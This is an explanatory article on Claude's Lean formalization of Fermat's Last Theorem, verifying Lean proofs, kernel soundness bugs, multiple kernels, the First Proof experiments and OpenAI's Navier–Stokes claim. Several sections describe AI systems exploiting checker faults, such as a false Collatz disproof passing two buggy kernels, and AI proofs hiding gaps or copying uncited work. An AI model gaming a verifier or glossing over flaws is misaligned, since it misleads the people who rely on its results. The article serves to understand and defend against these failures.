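The Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng, whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalization, set Claude to work on the theorem. In the first attempts, the Claude agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated code.

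The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform Peng's group had designed. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that having many agents edit the same files works badly because a change to one lemma can force Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents working on related files get in one another's way. Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Once posted, the statement cannot change, so other agents can use it before anyone has proved it.

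An agent can prove a hard theorem by assuming several smaller ones, which it posts for others to prove. In one of the paper's examples, the main proof of a theorem about hypercubes imports four such results. The platform keeps a graph of these dependencies and marks a theorem as proved once everything it depends on has a proof. Agents can search plain-language descriptions of the statements, so they are less likely to prove the same result twice. If a statement is false, an agent can submit a proof of its negation.

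The successful run switched to the Prove2Me platform and also used a new system for managing the agents. Anthropic credits the switch to Prove2Me, but reports no experiment that separates the effects of the two changes. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success, which leaves out the new management system. Peng helped design the platform, so an outside comparison would be useful.

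### The run in August

The successful run started on 7 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes a timeline:

| Day | What the agents had proved |
|---|---|
| 1 | That suitable Taylor–Wiles primes exist |
| 2 | One case of Mazur's theorem, and the switch from 3 to 5 |
| 5 | The case of Mazur's theorem that the Frey curve needs |
| 8 | The central step of Ribet's argument |
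| 11, morning | The case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem that the proof needs |
| 11, 10 pm | Ribet's theorem and R = T, both in the form the proof needs, and with them Fermat's Last Theorem |

The agents often overestimated how long a step would take. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. On day 10, an agent took just over two hours to complete a step that another had expected to take weeks, mainly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

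Agents usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it. On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Lean would have rejected any purported proof of the lemma, but the second review saved the agents from wasting time trying to prove it.

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500 of them in the final proof. The proof is about 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib.

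People wrote no mathematics during the run except the one-line statement of the theorem. They gave occasional encouragement and advice on priorities, such as Peng's "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". (The Next Web says that human input was two sentences, but the two that Anthropic quotes are examples.)

The agents also relied on a good deal of earlier human work. They followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and built on Mathlib. The opening reduction comes from the Imperial blueprint. Only 106 of the 60,474 files are adapted from the Imperial project and an earlier formalization of a special case of the theorem, but they include some of the code for comparing R and T.

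Claude produced about six billion output tokens, which are small pieces of text. The Next Web calculates that they would cost $300,000 at a comparable model's list price, or $100 to $150 for each of the 2,000 to 3,000 pages Buzzard estimated. This figure is rough because it omits the text the agents read, and Anthropic doesn't pay list price for its own model. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant.

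### Checking 13 million lines

When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, nobody had yet checked the proof as a whole. The platform compiles each proof separately and assumes the statements it depends on are true. If two theorems each relied on the other, both could pass this test without either having a real proof. One of the Claude agents explained this to the team that night and recommended describing the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

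The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning. A day later, it built the whole proof as a single Lean project, which showed that the final theorem used only Lean's three standard axioms and contained no `sorry`. The team then used a separate tool to compare the theorem's statement with a reference version. A second kernel, written independently in Rust, also accepted the proof.

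Even a one-line formal statement can be wrong. In a later post on Xena, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anthropic's build also derives Mathlib's statement of the theorem, which human experts have reviewed.

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, like that of the abc conjecture, is short and elementary, so a reader does not have to check how Claude defined a modular curve. A bad definition could have prevented the agents from finishing the proof, or made an intermediate theorem weaker than its name suggests, but it could not have changed the meaning of the final theorem.

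Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the code before the announcement. He tried to compile it on his own machine, ran out of memory, and told the company he could not vouch for anything until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where it compiled. According to The Next Web, he also had an AI agent list every line that was not a definition or a proof, in case the code exploited a fault in Lean. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a harmless tactic, and judged cheating extremely unlikely.

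Buzzard's check, which he ran on a borrowed machine, is the most important outside evidence for the result. The code is public, so others can repeat the check, but a full build takes almost six hours even on a machine as large as the one he borrowed.

### What the formal proof adds

Buzzard had put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, and thought most number theorists were completely sure. He thinks the formalization follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing to the mathematics. Anthropic reports no case where the agents had to repair an error in the published proof. The result "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science.

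He was much more impressed by what it showed about AI. Superinteressante's *Como o Claude Code formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat* quotes him as telling *Nature* that this had been fantasy two years earlier. His April doubts about definitions now look too pessimistic, since Claude formalized modular curves and many other objects that Mathlib lacked. But Claude has not fully met his challenge on Mazur's theorem, because it proved only the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. It did the same for the theorems of Ribet, Wiles and Langlands–Tunnell, so mathematicians who use the general versions must still rely on the published proofs.

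The code is also hard to reuse. About two weeks after the run, the team asked Claude to compare its proof with the Imperial project's work. Claude reported that its own files have no comments explaining the mathematics. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Updating the proof to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 19% of the proof files individually. This is Claude's account of its own work, but anyone can check the figures in the public code.

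Mathlib could not accept the code in this form, and its reviewers already have a long backlog. Buzzard, who helps maintain the library, says it does not currently accept reviews by AI systems and that people are reluctant to review AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor.

In Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard said that AI formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". Six weeks later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote that this formalization "probably has little ongoing value". The two statements are compatible. The code is sound enough to support more proofs, since Claude's later theorems build on its earlier ones, but mathematicians are unlikely to want to work with it.

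Buzzard is continuing his own project. His grant requires him to add basic number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which he doubts Anthropic will do. Claude suggested that its files could be a worked reference for people writing the missing parts of Mathlib, instead of something to copy.

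## What must be checked before "verified in Lean" can be believed?

When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to examine Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he would not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. In November 2026, in a post on Xena, he set out four questions to ask whenever somebody claims that Lean has checked a proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that very statement? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean? (Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* puts the same four questions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared later that month.)

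Buzzard was responding to an argument about 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, many of them with Lean code. Some people assumed that the papers with Lean code must be correct. Others pointed out that Lean had recently had a soundness bug and that AI systems exploit such faults, and concluded that passing Lean's check meant little. Buzzard thinks the code is real evidence only once somebody has answered the four questions, which nobody had yet done for many of the OpenAI papers.

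### When the formal statement is wrong

Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, slightly rearranged, looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and `Prop` marks the definition as a statement, not a number or a function. The definition means that if n is a natural number greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0. Excluding only that case is not enough, because 0³ + 5³ = 5³. The statement must require a and b to be positive, which makes c positive too.

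Lean compiles this definition without a warning because a false statement can still be well formed. It would reject any attempted proof of the statement, so a mistake of this kind wastes people's time but doesn't lead anyone to believe a false theorem.

Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Suppose somebody repairs the definition but types `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem now covers no numbers, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of a statement still named `FermatsLastTheorem`.

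In December 2025, Rute asked other Lean users what it should take to accept a Lean proof of an open problem (*Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*). Boris Alexeev thought that when nobody is trying to cheat, the biggest problem was misformalization, where a formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Timothy Chow pointed out that a famous conjecture is the easier case, because the community can agree on one formal statement and examine it thoroughly. It is much harder for an ordinary referee to tell whether a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a new preprint, even with a cooperative author.

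Some famous conjectures are hard to state too. The Hodge conjecture is, roughly, that certain topological features of a space defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers come from smaller spaces inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. Stating this in Lean requires the cycle class map, which assigns to each smaller space the feature it produces, and Mathlib doesn't have that map yet. Google DeepMind keeps a collection of open problems stated in Lean, called Formal Conjectures. By November 2026, somebody had proposed adding a statement of the Hodge conjecture that relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

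Mathematicians can test such definitions by proving simple facts about them, such as that they give the known answer in easy cases. For the classification of finite simple groups, the proof itself was a strong test of the definitions. An open conjecture has no proof, so a reader can check its definitions only through the simple facts and by reading the 10,000 lines.

A formal statement can also be correct but belong to a different theorem. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. For around 38 (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself, but it is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that its Lean code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's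 impression is that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have been misled.

### Compiling code from a stranger

Rute says that purported proofs written by cranks and by AI systems often don't compile. If a proof compiles, two blue check marks appear beside the theorem in Lean's editor. They mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

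Before Buzzard tried to compile Claude's proof, he put it in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer from which a program cannot reach anything else. He explains that AI-generated code could in theory delete all your files. A proof could do this because tactics are programs, and Lean runs them when it compiles the file. Lean's reference manual warns that a determined attacker's code can compromise the whole computer, after which no further check on that machine can be trusted.

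The manual separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the user or exploit a bug. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This grouping doesn't depend on what AI systems intend, because a system rewarded in training for proofs that Lean accepts may learn to exploit a fault in Lean.

In April 2025 a Lean user, Wang Jingting, noticed that some of the proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, were invalid. In the version of Lean that the system used, a search command sometimes failed and inserted a `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, without warning. Listing the axioms each proof relied on would have revealed this immediately.

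Size is a more ordinary obstacle. Claude's 13 million lines were too much for Buzzard's own machine. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions a project on another theorem with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He says the current way of rechecking proofs with separate kernels does not scale to projects this large. As proofs grow, fewer people will be able to answer Buzzard's second question for themselves.

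### A false proof with the right check marks

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is a few lines long and has both blue check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a low-level Lean function that extracts part of a text. For one absurd input, the function's definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. The proof gets the first result from the definition and the second by running the compiled code, and concludes that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

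The proof uses an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. `#print axioms` lists this option as a fourth axiom beside the three standard ones. Anyone who listed the axioms would have known to look further, even though the check marks alone made the proof look sound. Lean's developers fixed a related memory fault about three hours after the report and the disagreement itself five days after it.

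Checking the axiom list doesn't catch everything. Rute mentions a simple trick in which the author declares variables with contradictory properties before the theorem, so the theorem holds only for objects that cannot exist. A file can also change the meaning of a symbol. If it redefines addition, `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` looks the same but is no longer about sums.

### How comparator isolates the statement

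Comparator, a tool from Lean FRO, deals with these tricks by keeping the statement and the proof in separate files. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, describes the procedure:

1. The person who wants to be convinced writes a file called Challenge. It contains the theorem's statement, with `sorry` where the proof should be. This person also lists the axioms that the proof may use.
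2. The person or AI system with a proof supplies a second file, called Solution, with the same theorem and a complete proof.
3. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the results as a record of definitions and proofs.
4. It compares everything that the statement depends on in the two records, including basic definitions such as those of the natural numbers and addition. If anything differs, the proof fails.
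5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, then runs the whole record through the kernel again.

The export protects the checker from any harmful code that runs while the Solution file compiles. Lean normally stores compiled results in files that it loads straight into memory, and an attacker could tamper with such a file. The exported record contains definitions and proof steps but no tactics for Lean to run, so any harmful program can only have run earlier, inside the sandbox.

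For Fermat's Last Theorem, the reader then needs to examine only a few lines and the parts of Mathlib they rely on, not the other 13 million lines. The redefined addition fails at step 4, and the Trail of Bits proof fails at step 5. The contradictory variables also fail, because they would change the theorem's statement.

The guarantee holds only if the sandbox works, the Challenge file and its imports are trustworthy, and the user has not already compiled the Solution file on the same machine, because doing so might have altered the Challenge file. Comparator cannot check whether the Challenge file accurately expresses what the paper says, so it does not help answer Buzzard's first question.

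Even a correct Challenge file is not enough when it leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. The tool's page gives an example in which the solver must supply a statement X and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if X is. The person who set the problem wants X to be "true" or "false", but the solver can define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator would accept this, so its developers say that such answers always need a separate review, possibly by a person.

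### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Comparator also relies on the kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept proofs of false statements.

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, a malicious program could use the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was unaffected because it runs the kernel on the exported record, separately from the proof's own programs.

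The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and nanoda, a separate kernel, accepted it.

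The disproof was not valid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof, and reported the bug. De Moura wrote a postmortem on 1 August, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new types of data, and for some of them the kernel builds a simplified helper type. The bug was that the kernel never checked parts of the original definition that the helper left out. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`, and so to a proof of anything.

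The rules of Lean's logic were sound, but the kernel had failed to apply one of them. The part of Lean that processes what users type checks that rule, so only a program that passed its definition directly to the kernel could exploit the bug. An author was very unlikely to trigger it by accident. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges that comparator would not have stopped someone who did it on purpose. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

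Nanoda made the check that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and the developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file passed an older version that still had the bug. The official kernel never inspected one expression in the proof, and the proof was built so that the old nanoda would wrongly accept that expression. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

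### The bug hunt

The developers then searched the kernel for similar faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes, which include the two fixes from July:

| Type of change | Number | Affecting comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes for soundness bugs | 5 | 2 |
| Fix for a possible soundness bug | 1 | 0 |
| Fixes for faults not known to affect soundness | 2 | Not applicable |
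| Extra checks, as a precaution | 4 | Not applicable |

Besides the Collatz bug, the search found one other bug that could have made comparator accept a false proof. Also using an up-to-date external checker such as nanoda would have protected against both.

Five soundness bugs in one release is a lot for the part of the system that everything else depends on. But people had just begun to search with much better tools, so the number doesn't mean that Lean had become less reliable. Machine Logic's blog post about the Collatz affair, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says that users have also found soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, and that another could turn up tomorrow.

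### More than one kernel

The Collatz proof passed two kernels only because each had its own bug. A bad proof produced by a faulty tactic would have to hit a bug in both kernels by chance, so using two kernels helps protect against accidents. It protects less against an AI system searching for anything that will pass, because the system can look for a proof that exploits both bugs, and Kumar's file shows that such proofs exist. Each additional kernel makes that search harder if its bugs differ from those in the others.

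Since October 2026, Lean has come with four kernels besides the official one. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all of them:

| Kernel | Language | Relation to the others | What people have proved about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | The reference version | Nothing comparable |
| nanoda | Rust | Written independently | Nothing comparable |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Some parts are correct |
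| con-leche | Lean | A separate program, kept in step with the official kernel | It is consistent, if a certain set theory is |
| con-ron | Rust | A translation of con-leche | It carries out con-leche's method correctly |

A kernel written in another language can still have the same bugs. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the C++ code, probably shares some of its bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". The Collatz bug did turn out to be in both kernels. But Carneiro found an earlier soundness bug in Lean while working on lean4lean, and the developers fixed it.

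Lean's Kernel Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed. In Superinteressante's interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that community members checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. The same article notes that mathematicians still disagree about whether the proof answers the original problem. Running more checkers cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about the statement that was proved.

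### A kernel with a proof

Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent, meaning it can never accept a proof of `False`. The consistency proof uses a model, which is a way of reading Lean's types as sets and the objects of each type as the set's elements. It shows that everything the kernel accepts has such a reading. `False` is read as the empty set, which has no element that could be a proof of `False`. The consistency proof rules out the sort of programming mistake behind the Collatz bug.

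The proof doesn't slow con-leche down. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, executing 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

De Moura says that con-leche is not bulletproof. Its proof is about the program as written in Lean, but a computer runs the compiled version, and there may be bugs in the compiler or in supporting software, such as the code that handles very large numbers. The bug that Trail of Bits found was of this kind: the definition was fine, but the compiled code did something else. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, carries out the same method. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to be in Rust's as well, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected against compiler bugs. The second kernel adds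 no protection against a flaw in the method, because both kernels use the same one.

### Gödel's limit

Con-leche's proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is too weak to build a model of Lean's logic. Lean arranges its types in an endless series of levels, and the model needs a set for each level large enough to contain everything that can be built there. Carneiro's model gets these sets from additional axioms, under which certain enormous infinite sets exist.

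It would be better to prove this set theory consistent than to assume it, but there is a limit to what can be proved. Let S be any system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check, and let Con(S) be the statement that no proof in S ends in a contradiction. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so S can express Con(S) as a statement about whole numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if S is consistent, it cannot prove Con(S). His argument uses a sentence G, built to mean "S does not prove G".

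- Suppose S proves G. Checking that proof is a finite calculation, so S can also prove that a proof of G exists. But G means that none exists, so S contradicts itself.
- Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G. That is exactly what G means, so Con(S) implies G.
- This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside S, so S proves "if Con(S), then G". If S could prove Con(S) as well, it would also prove G, and we have just seen that a consistent S does not.

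Lean can therefore prove con-leche consistent only by using an assumption that Lean cannot prove if its own logic is consistent. One could prove the assumption from stronger axioms, but would then have to ask whether those axioms are consistent. The same is true of Rocq, Isabelle and mathematics on paper. A system that proved its own consistency without such an assumption would be no more trustworthy, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

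A contradiction in the underlying axioms is probably the least worrying thing that could go wrong with a Lean proof. The bugs of July and August were a much more practical problem. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and most theorems need only a small part of its strength. If someone did find a contradiction, mathematicians would have to re-examine ordinary published proofs as well as Lean proofs.

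### Did Claude mark its own work?

Relying on con-leche looks circular. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. Claude also wrote the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and many other proofs that people may now check with con-leche. The official Lean kernel, the one with the bugs, checked con-leche's consistency proof.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers a simpler version of the objection, that one computer is checking another's work. It replies that a language model is statistical while a proof checker follows fixed rules, and that kernels in several languages allow cross-checking. Both points are correct, but they don't fully answer the objection here, because Claude also wrote the checker.

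If con-leche has a serious flaw, and its consistency proof passed the official kernel because of a bug in that kernel, con-leche might accept false theorems. Someone who requires every kernel to accept a proof would still be no worse off for including con-leche, because an extra checker can only add rejections. A false theorem would also have to pass the official kernel and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote. The danger would come from using con-leche alone because its consistency proof had been accepted.

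The consistency proof is itself an ordinary Lean proof, so people can also check it with nanoda and any other kernel that Claude did not write. Buzzard's first question still applies, so somebody has to read the formal statement and confirm that "consistent" has its usual meaning and that the proof assumes only the set theory. That is far less work than reading the kernel's code line by line, and a person who knows logic can do it without relying on Claude.

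## What happens when AI systems produce proofs faster than people can check them?

Lean can check a proof only after somebody has written it in Lean. AI systems also write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and people still have to read those. In 2026, AI systems began to write such proofs much faster than experts could read them.

### The First Proof experiment

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started First Proof, an experiment to find out how often AI-produced proofs are right. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that AI systems search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they have solved a problem or looked up the answer. The mathematicians therefore chose ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of about five pages or less that nobody had posted online. They published the questions on 5 February and kept the answers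 encrypted for about a week.

Public AI models wrote a confident proof for each of the ten questions, but only two were correct. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, adds that a nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. OpenAI ran its newest internal models for a week, with feedback from mathematicians, and thought six of its ten answers were probably right. Others soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. The organizers could not enforce limits on human help and did not grade the entries, so this round was inconclusive.

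For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves, with no human input. Thirty experts then met at Harvard to referee the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each solution had two or three referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was sure that a competent mathematician could fix it and saw no need to review the correction. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by this standard, at least one of the four systems solved seven of the ten problems.

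The third batch followed in October. ProofCouncil, a program from an academic team, scored highest in both refereed rounds. It has several AI models work on a problem and criticize one another's attempts.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Informal | Blind refereeing | Blind refereeing, with negative scores for wrong answers |
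| OpenAI's public model alone | No official score | 4 or 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | Did not exist in this form | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cost of OpenAI's model | Not recorded | $117 | $36 |
| Cost of ProofCouncil | Not recorded | About $3,200 | $1,888 |

The June scores are uncertain because some solutions were close to the line between minor and major revisions. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own paper, counts six, while First Proof's October announcement (2026) implies seven. The columns are not strictly comparable because the questions were new each time.

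The referees in June noticed that the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some solutions justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that did not contain it. It is therefore risky to read only the first part of an AI-written proof closely and trust the rest, as one of Greiffenhagen's referees did with a paper.

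Other faults were unrelated to difficult steps. One solution tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer. Three solutions to a geometry problem closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of them did not cite it. By October the citations had improved, but the referees found them adequate in only four of the ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

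Checking these solutions took much longer than writing them. In June, 30 experts spent two days on 39 solutions of at most 12 pages, about a day and a half of expert time per solution. OpenAI's model took about 40 minutes to write each one, at an average cost of $12. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, calls the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

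A system that declines to answer when it has no good proof saves referees this work. The negative scores in October were meant to encourage that, and the chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's entry left some problems unanswered. All the solutions from the entry based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors.

### Can language models do the grading?

The shortage of readers would matter less if AI systems could referee proofs as well as they write them. The best results come from competition problems. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap models grade 1,000 olympiad solutions that people had already graded. When all three passed a solution, the human graders agreed 85.5% of the time, so about one approval in seven was wrong. A majority vote accepted 91.2% of the solutions that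 people had passed, but also accepted more bad ones.

These graders had a correct proof and a marking scheme to compare each solution with. A referee of a new theorem has neither.

The share of a grader's approvals that are wrong also depends on how many of the proofs it receives are correct. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 proofs are correct, it approves 450 correct proofs and 50 wrong ones. If only 100 are correct, it approves 90 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones, so half of its approvals are wrong. A grader that works well on a strong system's proofs could therefore be nearly useless on chatbot proofs submitted by the public, if few of those are correct.

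Research-level tests are smaller. *GTBench* (2026) compared a model grader with three human experts on graduate-level graph theory and found mostly moderate agreement. The results suggest that the grader has trouble detecting subtle errors in definitions when a proof is long. The grader gave GPT-5's proofs an accuracy of 82% and the experts gave them 81%, but the grader and the experts may have failed different proofs.

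*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests a grader that examines each step separately. The grader rejected a flawed solution to one of the February problems in nine of ten runs. In the other run, it marked the bad step as valid at the outset and never examined it carefully. This was a single proof, which the researchers had shortened for the test, so the one miss in ten does not give a general error rate. It does show that the grader can reach different verdicts on the same proof, and someone who runs it only once cannot tell whether that run missed an error.

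Before looking for errors, a grader can also do the simpler check of whether the proof addresses the assigned problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which uses the First Proof referee reports as a test, has the model do this.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

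∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, and ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an external force such as gravity. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the external force. The second equation is the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

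The official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited space | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in space | None | The same as A |
| C | Unlimited space | Smooth | Some smooth start and smooth force have no solution that stays smooth with finite energy |
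| D | A pattern that repeats in space | Smooth | Some smooth start and smooth force have no solution that stays smooth |

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem, that smooth solutions can break down in unbounded space and in a periodic domain. In its example, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its energy remains finite.

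OpenAI says that about 10,000 agents at a time worked on the problem and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. It says GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result on a call with reporters before it published the proof, so at first there was nothing to check. Stan (2026) complained about this the same day in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. The company then released a 166-page paper and the Lean code. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians were still struggling with the text two weeks after the announcement, and several said it had taught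 them little.

Most mathematicians therefore accepted the theorem before anyone had refereed the paper. Their confidence depends on the Lean code and on the formal statement matching C. NPR doesn't name anyone who compared the formal statement with C.

### Does a proof with a force answer the question?

Mathematicians disagree about whether OpenAI answered the original question, because C is not the opposite of A. If A is false, then C is true, since zero counts as a smooth force. But A and C could both be true. OpenAI's example cannot show whether A is true, because a fluid at rest stays at rest forever if nothing pushes it.

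The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says that the published text makes a narrower claim than the announcement did. Someone asking whether a fluid can break down by itself can reasonably say that OpenAI proved something else.

The problem is still nontrivial with a force, because the force f must be smooth. Without that requirement, C would be easy, since one could choose any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and let f be whatever balances the two sides. Normally that f blows up as well. In OpenAI's example, the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction all grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

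Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had come close to this with a method that builds a flow from infinitely many layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits them with the strategy behind OpenAI's proof and quotes Fefferman as "thrilled that the problem was solved". His opinion carries weight because he wrote the official problem description, under which a proof of C counts as a solution. OpenAI seems to have solved the prize problem as written and left open what happens without a force. The company says it does not intend to claim the prize.

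### Buckmaster and Alpöge

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted three related results, which they had found with the help of several AI models. One was that solutions to the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth force. They had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August but had planned to spend longer on the write-up. Buckmaster apologized for one of the three papers, which he called "AI slop".

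Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI, or its agents, knew far more about the pair's approach than the company admits. OpenAI says it acted on a rumour and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

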